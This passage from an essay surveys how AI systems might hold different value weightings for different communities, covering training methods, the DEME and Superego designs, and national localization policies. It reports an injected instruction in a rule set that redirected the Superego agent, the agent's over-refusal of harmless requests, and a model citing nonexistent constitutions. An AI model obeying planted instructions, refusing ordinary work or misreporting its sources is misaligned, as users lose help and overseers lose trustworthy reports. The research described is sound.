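The record needs to include the model's version because an update can change decisions even if the profile stays the same. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which inferred models' values from their clinical decisions, warns that its results hold only for the versions tested. The value rankings also changed when physicians re-labelled which values were at stake in each case. A hospital should therefore rerun a fixed set of old cases after every update and check for changed decisions.

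### Where the weights can be kept

Developers have several ways to give one system more than one weighting:

| Method | Stored in advance | Changed at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | A text for each community | The text in front of the request |
| Weight-conditioned model | One model trained on many weightings | The weights in the prompt |
| Interpolation | One trained model for each value | The proportions of the blend |
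| Add-on modules | A shared model and a small file for each community | The active file |
| Activation steering | A direction in the model's activations for each value | The directions added to the activations |
| Closest match | A list of target scores for each community | The target that software compares the options with |

Written instructions are the easiest to read and revise. A hospital can put "equity matters more than total benefit" in front of every request, or write a longer constitution with examples. But the model must work out how much more equity matters. Writing "equity 0.5, benefit 0.4" doesn't solve this, because an ordinary model has not learned how a weight of 0.5 should affect its answers, and the numbers mean nothing without a scale.

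Training can teach a model to follow numerical weights. Researchers write π(y|x) for the probability that a model, or policy, gives response y to request x, and π(y|x,w) when that probability also depends on a list of weights, w. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a system of this kind called MAESTRO. At each step of training, software draws a set of weights, turns it into a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", puts the sentence in front of a request and collects the model's response. Because the model is trained on many weightings, users can enter new ones later without retraining it.

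An older method, Rewards-in-Context, converts the user's weights into one set of target scores and prompts the model for a response that would earn them. *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (2026) instead lets the user supply any formula for rewarding a response's attributes, which takes more computation for each answer. All three methods cover only the values or attributes that the developers trained on, so a community that recognised duties to ancestors could not add them by changing a weight.

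Interpolation blends models instead of prompts. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), researchers start from one pre-trained model and train a separate copy for each reward. They then average the copies' parameters, the numbers inside the network:

θ = λ1θ1 + λ2θ2 + …

Each θ on the right is one copy's parameters, and each λ is that copy's share of the blend. If a parameter is 2.0 in the benefit copy and 3.0 in the equity copy, a blend of 70% benefit and 30% equity sets it to 2.3. Developers can choose the shares after training, so a few copies can produce any number of blends. But giving the equity copy a share of 0.3 does not necessarily give equity a weight of 0.3 in the system's decisions, because behavior may not change in proportion to the parameters. Someone would have to test the blends to find which trade-off each one produces.

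*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) keeps a single model and learns a short prefix for each reward, which gives one policy per reward. The system mixes these policies by weight as it answers. In one example, where a user wants two cinema tickets, changing the weights changes what the model does as well as how it writes. The model buys the tickets when most of the weight is on correctness, but when most of it is on correct formatting, the model produces a well-formed command that only looks up show times.

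Add-on modules suit communities whose values are easier to show in examples than to write down. A common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the shared model's parameters fixed and trains a small set of numbers to add to them. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA to train separate models on the ratings of different social groups. The drawback is that nobody can read a module, so an auditor can only test how the model behaves with it loaded.

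Steering changes the model's activations while it works on a request. Che and Wu warn in their ethics statement that this can weaken safeguards or favour harmful and privacy-invasive responses. The same could happen with any method that alters the model itself, so a developer should have separate software check that the floor still holds after the profile has taken effect.

### Choosing the closest match

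A model can also leave the final choice to ordinary code. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, call their version few-shot comparative regression. The model receives a question, the possible answers, the definition of one attribute, such as care, and five similar cases with scores. It states its reasons and then scores every answer on that attribute from 0 to 1. After it has done this for each attribute, the code measures how far each answer's scores are from the community's target and picks the nearest:

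Distance = √((s1 − t1)² + (s2 − t2)² + …)

Each s is an answer's score on an attribute, and each t is the target for that attribute. The model never receives the targets, so its own preferences have less influence on the choice. The system can also keep the scores and apply a new community's targets to them without running the model again.

However, a target sets the scores a policy should have, not how much each value matters. If the hospital entered Profile 1's weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as its target, a policy with those scores would match perfectly and rank above A, even though A is better on all three values. The hospital could instead set the target to the maximum score on each value. B would then be closest, at a distance of 0.57 against 0.73 for A, but this would give all three values equal importance.

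Adams and colleagues leave uneven weights to future work. One way to add them is to multiply each squared gap by the value's weight. With Profile 1 and a target of full marks, the weighted sums of squares are 0.130 for A, 0.115 for B and 0.156 for C, so the hospital gets B. The additive formula with the same weights and the autonomy floor selects A. The results differ because squaring counts one large shortfall, such as A's on equity, more heavily than several small ones. A community that votes on weights therefore needs to know which formula they will be used in.

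### A limit of additive weights

Some reasonable choices are impossible under any additive weighting. Suppose a medical chatbot can break bad news in three ways, which it scores on honesty and kindness. The blunt truth scores (1, 0), a comforting lie scores (0, 1) and a gentle but incomplete answer scores (0.45, 0.45). Let w be the weight on honesty, so that the weight on kindness is 1 − w. The totals are:

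- Blunt truth: w
- Comforting lie: 1 − w
- Gentle answer: 0.45w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45

Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. So at least one of the first two answers totals 0.5 or more and beats the gentle answer. No weighting selects the gentle answer, although many people would prefer it to either extreme.

In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) state the general result that a weighted sum cannot reach the parts of the Pareto frontier that bend inwards. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that can't be improved on for one value without a loss on another. On a graph of honesty against kindness, the straight line between the two extreme answers passes through (0.5, 0.5). The gentle answer lies below that line, so one of the extreme answers has a higher weighted sum whatever the weights.

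A defender of additive weights could reply that the chatbot should alternate between the extremes. Over many conversations it would average 0.5 on both values, which is better than 0.45. This works when only the average matters, as when a mobile clinic visits two villages in alternate weeks, but not for patients, since half of them would hear a lie and the other half would get no kindness.

Requiring a score of at least 0.4 on each value would leave only the gentle answer. Choosing the option with the highest minimum score would also select it, as would the closest-match method with a target of full marks, because the gentle answer is 0.78 from that target and either extreme is 1 away. The developer could also keep the weighted sum but transform the scores. If the chatbot took the square root of every score, the gentle answer would get 0.67 on each value and would win for any honesty weight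 between 0.33 and 0.67. Each of these remedies treats a very low score on one value as worse than the plain sum implies, which is a moral judgement that the weights alone do not express. A model trained to maximise a weighted sum of rewards has the same limitation, whatever weights a user puts in its prompt.

### DEME: explicit scores, tiers and vetoes

DEME, the Democratically Governed Ethics Module Engine, is part of ErisML, a Python library for AI agents in places such as homes, hospitals and factories. It comes closer than most designs to the hospital's readable list of numbers. Other software turns raw data, such as medical records, into a standard set of ethical facts about each option, including the expected harm and whether there is consent. Small programs called ethics modules then judge the options from those facts alone.

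The second version of DEME scores each option from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions: physical harm, respect for rights, fairness, autonomy, privacy, effects on society and the environment, care, legitimacy and the quality of the evidence. A high score is good on every dimension except physical harm, where 1 means catastrophe, so anyone computing a weighted total has to reverse that scale first.

The modules belong to five tiers:

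- Tier 0 contains constitutional rules, which users cannot remove and which can veto an option outright.
- Tier 1 covers core safety and can also veto.
- Tier 2 covers rights and fairness, including consent.
- Tier 3 covers softer values such as beneficence, and its modules only advise.
- Tier 4 watches the system itself for drift and suspicious patterns.

Tiers 0 and 1 work as a floor. A fast layer runs the veto checks in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the full weighing takes 10 to 100 milliseconds. A profile contains the tier settings and dimension weights, and a user can create one by answering questions about short stories. An outside agent can use DEME to list the available profiles, evaluate a set of options or choose one under a named profile.

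The demonstration is a triage case with three options. The first treats a critically ill patient with chest pain who is also the most disadvantaged, the second treats a more stable patient, and the third involves discrimination that violates someone's rights. In a sample record, the system chooses the first patient under a profile called Jain-1. This shows that the parts fit together, but it hardly tests the weights, because benefit and equity both favour that patient and almost any profile would lead to the same choice.

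DEME's record-keeping is more useful. Each decision produces an audit file linked to others by hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. If someone later alters a file, its hash no longer matches. An auditor could therefore confirm which profile the system used, but not that the community approved the profile or that the facts were right.

The library also tests whether irrelevant changes affect the outcome. Reordering or renaming the options or paraphrasing the evidence should leave the decision the same, while loading another profile may change it. Any system with several profiles needs such a test, because otherwise nobody can tell whether decisions differ because of values or because of wording. A sample evaluator in the library passes perfectly by stripping out differences in wording before it decides. A hospital would find this harder, because whatever turns the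 doctors' notes into facts might itself be sensitive to wording.

DEME has the word "democratically" in its name, and a community could use it that way, but one manager could also answer the questions alone. The library's default weights come from 20,000 letters written between 1985 and 2017 to Dear Abby, an American advice column. A hospital in another country that kept these defaults would be rationing treatment according to the concerns of American newspaper readers.

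### The Superego agent: written rules and a dial

Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, built a second AI agent that checks the plans of the first before it acts. Users choose written rule sets, such as one for vegans, one for Jewish dietary law or one for schools. For each they set a level from 1, a gentle suggestion, to 5, an absolute requirement. A check then runs as follows:

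1. The Superego agent fetches the user's rule sets, their levels and a universal ethical floor.
2. It compares the proposed action with the floor and blocks any violation.
3. If the action passes, the agent checks it against the user's rules.
4. It allows an action that breaks none of them and blocks one that breaks a level-5 rule.
5. If the rules are ambiguous or conflict, it asks the user.
6. For less serious violations, it proposes an alternative that complies.

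The dial measures how strictly a rule applies, not how much one value weighs against another. It provides no way to trade off two rules at level 3, so if they conflict, the agent has to ask. Asking is reasonable when planning a dinner but not when rationing treatment. The agent also examines one proposed action at a time, so when it blocks one, the main system has to propose another.

In the published tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 52.6% of the harmful requests in a standard set without the agent and 99.4% with it. At first, the agent also raised refusals of harmless requests from about 5% to about 75%. In the tests with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Watson and colleagues rewrote the floor's instructions twice in plain language. This cut refusals of harmless requests from about 52% to 2.27%, the same rate as without the agent, and the model still refused 96.6% of the harmful ones.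 The tests are good evidence that written constraints can work and that people can correct them quickly. But they used only the universal floor, so they don't show how faithfully the agent follows a particular community's rules.

Two less formal trials were more worrying. When the researchers loaded 28 rule sets to plan a picnic, the model used only a few and justified its plan by citing "Rawlsian" and "Trauma-Aware" constitutions that did not exist. The researchers suggest limiting how many rule sets are active at once. The invented constitutions also mean that a model's account of which profile it used is not reliable, so the surrounding software should record the profile.

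In the other trial, the researchers hid an instruction in a rule set telling the Superego agent to ignore certain requests and have the other agent write a poem about trees. The Superego agent complied at first. After repeated attempts it treated the instruction as suspicious and refused, but it complied again once the researchers edited the floor to allow such overrides. Users will be able to publish rule sets in a planned marketplace and adapt each other's, so harmful instructions could spread this way. Ratings and flags from other users would catch some of them, but a hospital should load only rule sets that its own board has approved.

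### How well models follow a profile

Zhang and colleagues found that models readily shifted the values they expressed to match an assigned role or instruction, at least when nobody was trying to trick them. They tested this by giving ten models roles that favoured or opposed certain values, and by telling GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max directly to prioritise each of ten values.

To follow a weighting profile, a model must also change its responses by the right amount. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tests this with 500 prompts and ten models. It asks each model to value or reject something, either slightly or strongly, and compares the results with the model's ordinary response. A model that responded identically to "slightly" and "strongly" could not follow a profile, even if its responses always changed in the right direction.

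The emergency triage test measured amounts more exactly, using 1,248 versions of its cases. The researchers told models how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer someone unnecessarily. If this cost ratio is R and correct decisions cost nothing, a model should refer a patient whenever the probability of an emergency is above

1 / (1 + R)

At a ratio of 9, a model should refer anyone with more than a 10% chance of an emergency. If it refers only patients above 20%, it is behaving as if the ratio were 4. The researchers compared each model's decisions with its own probability estimates, so that a mistaken diagnosis would not look like a difference in values.

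Capable models generally adopted the ratio they were given, while weaker ones needed to reason explicitly before answering. The Claude models all moved in the right direction but usually not far enough. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* concludes that such steering is useful but that nobody should assume it has worked. A hospital could correct for a consistent shortfall by asking for a higher ratio than it wants, provided it measures the shortfall again after each update.

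Models do worse when a profile contains several moral values. Adams and colleagues used answers that people had labelled for care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and counted how often a method picked the answer closest to a target profile. Guessing would be right about half the time. Their method was right 55% to 56% of the time with two small models, averaged over all 117,649 possible targets. With a 70-billion-parameter model and a sample of the targets, it was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 54.8% when the researchers described the target in the prompt. Prompting did especially badly when the target had low scores, because the models tended to pick answers that scored high on every moral value.

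On qualities such as helpfulness and length, the same method scored 59.0% with a small model and 68.4% with the larger one. On moral values, the larger model improved the result by less than a percentage point. The labels may be part of the problem, because the three annotators for each answer often disagreed. The models are also much weaker than current ones. Even so, a method that chooses correctly in six cases out of ten is not accurate enough to use for rationing treatment.

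Describing a whole community to a model produces similar results. Lin and Wei gave 17 models a profile of a Reddit community and asked which of several comments, usually four, its members had preferred. On 12,149 questions, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, and GPT-4o 39%. The models did worse on small communities, which are the ones a universal system is most likely to neglect. Longer extracts from a community's conversations helped more than a summary. GPT-4o could identify the right community from its votes 84% of the time, so recognising a community is evidently much easier than predicting what it will prefer. Votes on Reddit also depend on jokes and timing, so 40% may understate how well the models captured the communities' values.

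Training on a community's own ratings may change a model only slightly. Ali and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers on gender-related topics from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's, and models trained on ratings by liberals or white people seemed more emotionally aware than those trained on ratings by conservatives or Black people. The differences were about 3 to 5 percentage points.

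Technical choices mattered more. Keeping all ratings when raters disagreed reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.158 for using the majority's rating and 0.039 for keeping only unanimous cases. Training for low toxicity alone reduced it by 0.243, compared with 0.159 when the model was also trained for emotional awareness. How an engineer handles disagreement could therefore affect the model more than which group is asked.

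The study does not show that each model suited its own group, because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the answers by one standard. Conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the original answers than liberal and white raters did, so they might also have rated their own groups' models more highly than GPT-4o-mini did. To find out whether a profile works, researchers have to ask the people it is meant to represent.

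### From survey answers to unfamiliar cases

A system can reproduce a community's survey answers and still decide new cases badly. Lin and Wei found that a model trained on community preferences simulated individuals' survey answers better than a prompted model did. Such simulations are useful to pollsters, but a hospital needs decisions about patients whom no survey described.

To get from a survey to a decision, a system must work out which values a case involves. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) does this in a separate step:

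Score of a value = the user's survey score × the value's relevance to the request

A language model rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the user's score for that value and steers its answer towards the two values with the highest weighted scores. A hypothetical user scores 0.9 on security, 0.8 on tradition, 0.7 on care for others and 0.6 on independence, and asks whether to move a confused parent into a nursing home. If the model rates care and independence as fully relevant and the other two as half relevant, the weighted scores are 0.45 for security, 0.40 for tradition, 0.70 for care and 0.60 for independence. The system will then stress care and independence, though the user ranked both below security and tradition.

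That may be the right answer, but it depends on the relevance ratings at least as much as on the survey. A community could approve every number in its profile and still object to which values the system rates as relevant to a nursing home decision. Picking the top two values also doesn't settle what to do if care for the parent conflicts with the parent's independence, which is where a weighting should help.

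A system can be accurate overall even if it ignores a community's profile. Suppose Profiles 1 and 2 lead to the same decision in 90% of a hospital's cases. A system that always applied Profile 1 would then be 90% accurate for the second community. Only the other 10% of cases can show whether the system uses Profile 2. In a proper test, members of each community would discuss and decide cases that the developers have never seen. Testers would then select the cases on which the communities differ and check whether the system's decision changes with the profile.

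For an agent that acts over many steps, the test should also look at actions. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) scores 14 models on what they do during a task. It separates adherence, how far an agent's actions fit a value, from priority, which value it favours when two conflict. It estimates a strength, θ, for each value from many such conflicts:

Probability that value 1 wins = θ1 / (θ1 + θ2)

If equity has a strength of 3 and benefit a strength of 1, equity should win three out of four conflicts between them. A hospital would also need to know how much benefit the agent gives up each time equity wins.

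### Whether norms can be stored at all

The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield thinks a deeper problem would remain even if models followed their profiles perfectly. People learn what their community accepts by watching what others criticise, punish or let pass, and these reactions keep changing. Hadfield uses the term "normative competence" for the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay that builds on this idea argues that an AI agent must read its community's norms when it acts, and that developers cannot load them in advance.

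The essay's reason is that every set of rules is incomplete. An AI agent that chooses suppliers for a shop might receive an email in which a supplier's salesperson insults a racial group. One community might want the agent to drop the supplier because the remark suggests disrespect for anti-discrimination law, while another might think a salesperson's opinions have nothing to do with trade. A profile could assign weights to civility and free speech without showing how either community would classify this email.

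A metric pluralist can reply that people can revise profiles. A hospital can change the numbers in a DEME profile or a MAESTRO prompt in seconds, and Watson and colleagues corrected most of their agent's unnecessary refusals in two rounds of rewriting. This answers the objection that stored norms must go out of date. It is less effective against the objection that they are incomplete, because people can revise a profile only after someone notices a mistake, and by then the agent may have made it thousands of times.

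Learning from sanctions has its own weakness, since powerful people are better at punishing than weak ones. An agent that adjusted to whoever complained most effectively would learn to neglect patients who never complain. It might also learn to avoid getting caught. The essay recognises the danger of agents learning to evade detection and argues that they should be normatively compliant as well as competent, meaning that they follow the community's norms even when a violation would probably go unpunished.

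It also proposes creating Model Specification Institutions to settle the norms. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries, chosen by democratic procedures and not by AI companies, would write a specification and publish examples and training data. An agent that meets an unclear case while working could send it to the institution and get either a human jury's ruling or a prediction of that ruling. The institution would regularly check its predictions against real juries.

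This narrows the dispute considerably, because a specification and a set of examples are stored norms too. The proposal adds a source to consult when those norms don't settle a case. For rationing, a published profile is still the better basis for ordinary decisions, since patients and doctors need to know the rule in advance and the same kinds of cases recur. The hospital could send the system's unclear cases to a standing panel and use the panel's rulings when renewing the profile. A shopping or business agent that faces new situations every hour would need to ask much more often, and a list of weights would determine much less of what it does.

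## Local versions that companies and governments already require

A local version of an AI system can differ from the standard one without weighing any value differently. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether to stop dialysis. A local version might answer in formal Estonian, which is a difference of style. It might leave out an argument, which changes the facts it presents. It might refuse to discuss assisted dying because local law forbids it. Or it might give the family's wishes more weight against the patient's own than the standard version does. Only this last change, in how the system trades one value against another, is metric pluralism in the strict sense. Companies and governments have mostly asked for other kinds of change.

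*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a framework for governments choosing a language model, explains some of the demand. Governments want a model that respects religious beliefs, taboos and regional customs, and many need to control how it handles laws or values that differ between provinces. They also worry that a general-purpose model will assume the law of a dominant foreign country applies and give advice that is unlawful where the user lives. A government can often fix this by having software look up local documents and pass them to the model, which gives the model new information without changing how it weighs values. Some governments may also want a model that helps preserve traditions that younger people are abandoning. That comes closer to setting the weights themselves, and those younger people might not choose the same ones.

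### OpenAI's localization policy

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, sets out a policy of adapting the company's global model for individual countries instead of helping them train their own from scratch. The only pilot it names is a version of ChatGPT that uses local curricula and teaching methods for students in Estonia. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* describes a nationwide deployment there, led by the education ministry through the AI Leap Foundation.

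A curriculum is mostly information. A teaching method is partly style, but it can also involve a trade-off. A tutor that withholds the answer so that students work it out puts their long-term learning ahead of their immediate request. If Estonian teachers wanted the tutor to withhold answers more often than teachers elsewhere did, that would be a small difference in how to weigh the two goals. OpenAI has not described the pilot in those terms.

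The policy includes what OpenAI calls red-line principles, which apply to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them for targeted exclusion, for manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. It also commits to protecting people's privacy. Because these principles are nearly all prohibitions, they leave most trade-offs open.

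OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers. A local version may use a different language or tone, but it must present the same facts and give each side of a question the same share of attention. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, ChatGPT will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT will also identify anything it has added.

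OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition of the company's rules for its models, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them come system rules, which only OpenAI can set or change, then developers' instructions, users' instructions and finally guidelines, which a model may set aside when the context suggests it should. The rule that a model should take an objective point of view has user-level authority. In consumer products, localization may not override any rule above a guideline, including this one, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

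Because of this exception, the promise about balance protects users from a government's preferences only until the government turns them into law. Suppose a user asks about same-sex marriage and the standard answer gives four arguments on each side. If a country's law bans the four arguments in favour, the local answer could contain only true statements and still be one-sided. The user would learn from the notice that something was missing, but would have to find the arguments elsewhere.

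The red lines still apply. Where they conflict with a local law, the model is supposed to provide safety-critical information anyway, add context or refuse the request. OpenAI therefore has to judge whether a law only restricts speech or goes further, for example by persecuting a minority. A government that disagreed with its judgment could ban the product, and OpenAI would then have to choose between keeping its red lines and operating in that country.

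The consumer promises also don't bind developers or the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions, whom OpenAI only encourages to follow them. Those organisations could include schools that use ChatGPT Edu and a government that buys a version for its own staff. The duty to disclose legal omissions is harder to avoid because it is also a system rule, which customers cannot switch off. OpenAI could change it with a system message, but it promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use such messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

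OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the December 2025 revision added principles for teenagers, and the August 2026 changes covered teenagers' relationships with chatbots, false premises and the limits of what a model can do. None of the listed changes concerns localization or legal compliance, though both revisions also included minor edits.

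On moral questions, the Model Spec has one default for all countries. A model asked whether euthanasia should be legal should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but if asked whether slavery should be legal, it should say that slavery is wrong. One example concerns jirgas, councils of elders that settle disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The good answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions that some rulings conflict with human rights standards, while the bad one says that modern courts should replace jirgas. The good answer still does not weigh tradition against individual rights the way a jirga would.

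OpenAI says that it does not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" and that intelligence alone cannot determine which ethical trade-offs a model should make. A metric pluralist might use these points to argue for local weights, but OpenAI uses them to justify having a public rulebook and letting users and developers give most of the instructions.

### The version for the United Arab Emirates

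OpenAI has confirmed much less about its Emirati project than the press has reported. On the day the localization policy came out, the news site Semafor reported that the company was working with G42, an AI conglomerate chaired by the UAE's national security adviser (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI officials told Semafor they were designing a fine-tuned ChatGPT for the country's government. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said it would accommodate the local political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

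Ordinary users in the UAE would still get the global ChatGPT, except that it would show a notice where Emirati law restricts an answer.

The government version could go further if the unnamed sources are right. A political line can affect which facts a chatbot mentions, for instance about how the country is governed, and also how it weighs values against each other. If an official asked whether to permit a demonstration, a model that followed the monarchy's line might give public order more weight against freedom of assembly than the standard model would. The government would have chosen this local weighting, and the people it governs might not share it. The weighting would also test the red line on civic participation and OpenAI's claim in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that its programme for countries is "rooted in democratic values". But the only evidence for such a model is one anonymous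 account of what the Emirati side hoped to get.

According to Albergotti, OpenAI makes local versions by further training an existing model, because training a new one would cost too much. Outsiders could therefore check a local version only by comparing its answers with the standard version's.

By November 2026 there was no clear public sign that OpenAI had released the government version. That month Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with the company. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* describes deals on government services, energy, investment and education, as well as a five-year pact between OpenAI and G42's Inception42, but does not mention a localized ChatGPT. Under one of the agreements, the government is converting selected regulations into a form that AI systems can read. The first pilot helps officials check food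 imports. Each AI assessment cites the regulation behind it, and officials make the final decision. A system like this applies local law, and it could do so in every country while weighing values the same way.

Another local arrangement changes where customers' data is stored and processed, but not the model's answers. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi firm named OpenAI partner* reports that business customers in the UAE have been able to keep their data in the country since November 2025 and to have the model process it there since August 2026. Governments often call this kind of control "sovereign AI".

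### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It tells Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity and to help people on their own terms. It also lists, in no particular order, many values that Claude may have to weigh, including individual liberty, equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups. Claude is supposed to use judgement to weigh them in each case, but a few prohibitions are absolute, such as the one against helping anyone build a weapon capable of mass casualties.

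Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not set different weights for different countries. Where ethical traditions disagree, Anthropic asks Claude to emphasise the strands concerned with cooperation, compromise and fair terms for living together. Leibo and colleagues similarly ask how people can live together, but Anthropic applies one approach to everybody. That approach would overrule the weighting of a tradition that valued purity of doctrine above compromise.

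Anthropic lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, adjust Claude's defaults within limits. For example, an operator can have it write one-sided arguments for debate practice. Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. This protection resembles OpenAI's notice of legal omissions, but it covers restrictions imposed by businesses as well as states.

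In its 2018 AI Principles, Google committed to respecting cultural, social and legal norms in the countries where it operates. The version it adopted in February 2025 dropped that commitment and refers to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Under Google's guidelines for the Gemini app, Gemini should follow the user's directions, within limits, and should not express a particular set of beliefs unless the user asks it to. A user can therefore request advice based on Confucian or Catholic priorities, but the guidelines do not set different priorities for different countries.

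### China's core socialist values

Chinese law comes closer to prescribing values by name. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold the core socialist values. The Communist Party officially lists 12 of these, including prosperity, harmony, freedom, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. The measures forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. They also require providers to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health.

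The measures do not rank the 12 values, so telling a Chinese hospital to uphold both prosperity and equality would not help it choose between policies A and B. The measures also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they probably would not cover a hospital that used a model only internally.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document detailing what compliance involves. It lists 31 risks, and the first group covers violations of the core socialist values. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must show that at least 90% of a sample of answers are acceptable. They also need two further sets of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of one set and no more than 5% of the other. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

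The questions a model must not refuse cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups. The model therefore has to discuss the political system acceptably, and a provider cannot comply by having it avoid politics altogether. The rule is partly about how facts are presented, and the rest of it is mainly legal prohibition.

A prohibition can reflect an extreme weighting of values by the government that imposes it, but a model can obey the prohibition without weighing anything, because the law removes options beforehand, like the hospital's autonomy floor. By banning certain criticism whatever its benefits, the Chinese government has in effect put political stability ahead of free expression. Germany made a different trade-off from the United States when it criminalised Holocaust denial. Two models could obey different speech laws and still trade benefit against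 equity at exactly the same rate.

### Ideological neutrality in the United States

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Truthfulness includes acknowledging uncertainty. Under the neutrality requirement, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models must not favour.

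The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts for language models. In practice, much of the requirement concerns disclosure. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. The order also directs officials to let vendors comply by disclosing things such as system prompts and evaluations.

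The truthfulness requirement concerns how a model presents facts. The neutrality requirement is harder to classify, because a model cannot give moral advice without weighting values. For example, the order criticises an AI model for saying that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The model's mistake was giving far too much weight to one value, not getting a fact wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec includes almost the same case, and its correct answer is that misgendering one person to stop a nuclear war would be acceptable. Nearly everyone would agree, but the government and the company are both endorsing particular trade-offs, even when they describe the goal as neutrality or objectivity.

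A federal hospital might want to use Profile 2, which gives equity a weight of 0.5. If a vendor had secretly trained that weighting into its model, it could well count as a hidden ideological judgement, but the exception for visible judgements would seem to cover it if the hospital wrote it into instructions its staff could read. The order therefore restricts who may set a weighting, and how openly, more clearly than it restricts the weighting itself. It leaves open whether patients, who never see the instructions, count as users.

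### Switzerland's Apertus

A country can also build its own model. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They published the model's parameters, training methods and data sources, and trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh.

Apertus's developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter with 11 articles, on subjects including preventing harm, personal autonomy, collective decisions, sustainability and the open handling of value conflicts. For contested topics, they used another language model to score possible answers by how well they fitted the charter. They then trained Apertus to prefer higher-scoring answers, so the charter directly affects the model's behaviour.

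The Swiss charter used to train Apertus does not list weights for its principles. An article on value conflicts can require a model to explain a trade-off without setting how much equity a hospital should give up for a given gain in health. The developers also surveyed a small number of Swiss residents, who overwhelmingly agreed with the principles. That is encouraging, but people in many other countries would probably agree too, since few would object to preventing harm or respecting autonomy. Anyone can download Apertus, so a user in Kenya gets a model trained on the Swiss charter unless someone retrains it.

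*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' positions with governments' votes in the United Nations General Assembly. It finds that even a model from a domestic firm need not reproduce its government's position, and that a foreign model can be close to a government on one issue and distant on another. This independence may be useful to an official who wants a second opinion, but it would mislead one who assumed the model reflected national policy. The study recommends testing models against a government's policy documents before using them in sensitive work, though those tests would not measure agreement with the public.

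### Where weightings do vary

In at least one case, OpenAI openly sets different priorities for users based on their age. For users aged 13 to 17, its models are supposed to refuse violent or sexual roleplay, intervene early when there are credible signs of danger, and encourage teenagers to involve a parent or another trusted adult. These rules give protection more weight relative to the user's freedom than it would have for an adult. A universalist can accept this difference because the same rules apply to teenagers in Tallinn and Abu Dhabi, and the reason for them is that teenagers are more vulnerable.

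Strict metric pluralism further requires that a system reach different decisions for two communities in the same kind of case, with the same facts, options and law, because it weighs values differently for each. None of the published policies and rules from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, China or the United States prescribes this for any community. Apertus comes closer because a national team wrote priorities for a national model, but the model applies them to every user. The reported Emirati version might qualify if it exists and does what the unnamed sources described.

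The companies' rules let customers practise metric pluralism themselves. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude and lets them replace the objective point of view with one they prefer. Two hospitals could use the same OpenAI model, one instructing it to put total benefit first and the other to put equity first, and neither instruction would come close to crossing a red line. Nobody would learn of this difference in weighting from the Model Spec or from a national localization policy. A health regulator that wanted to know how common such differences were would have to ask hospitals for the instructions they give their models.

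## Whether different weightings fragment a system's behaviour

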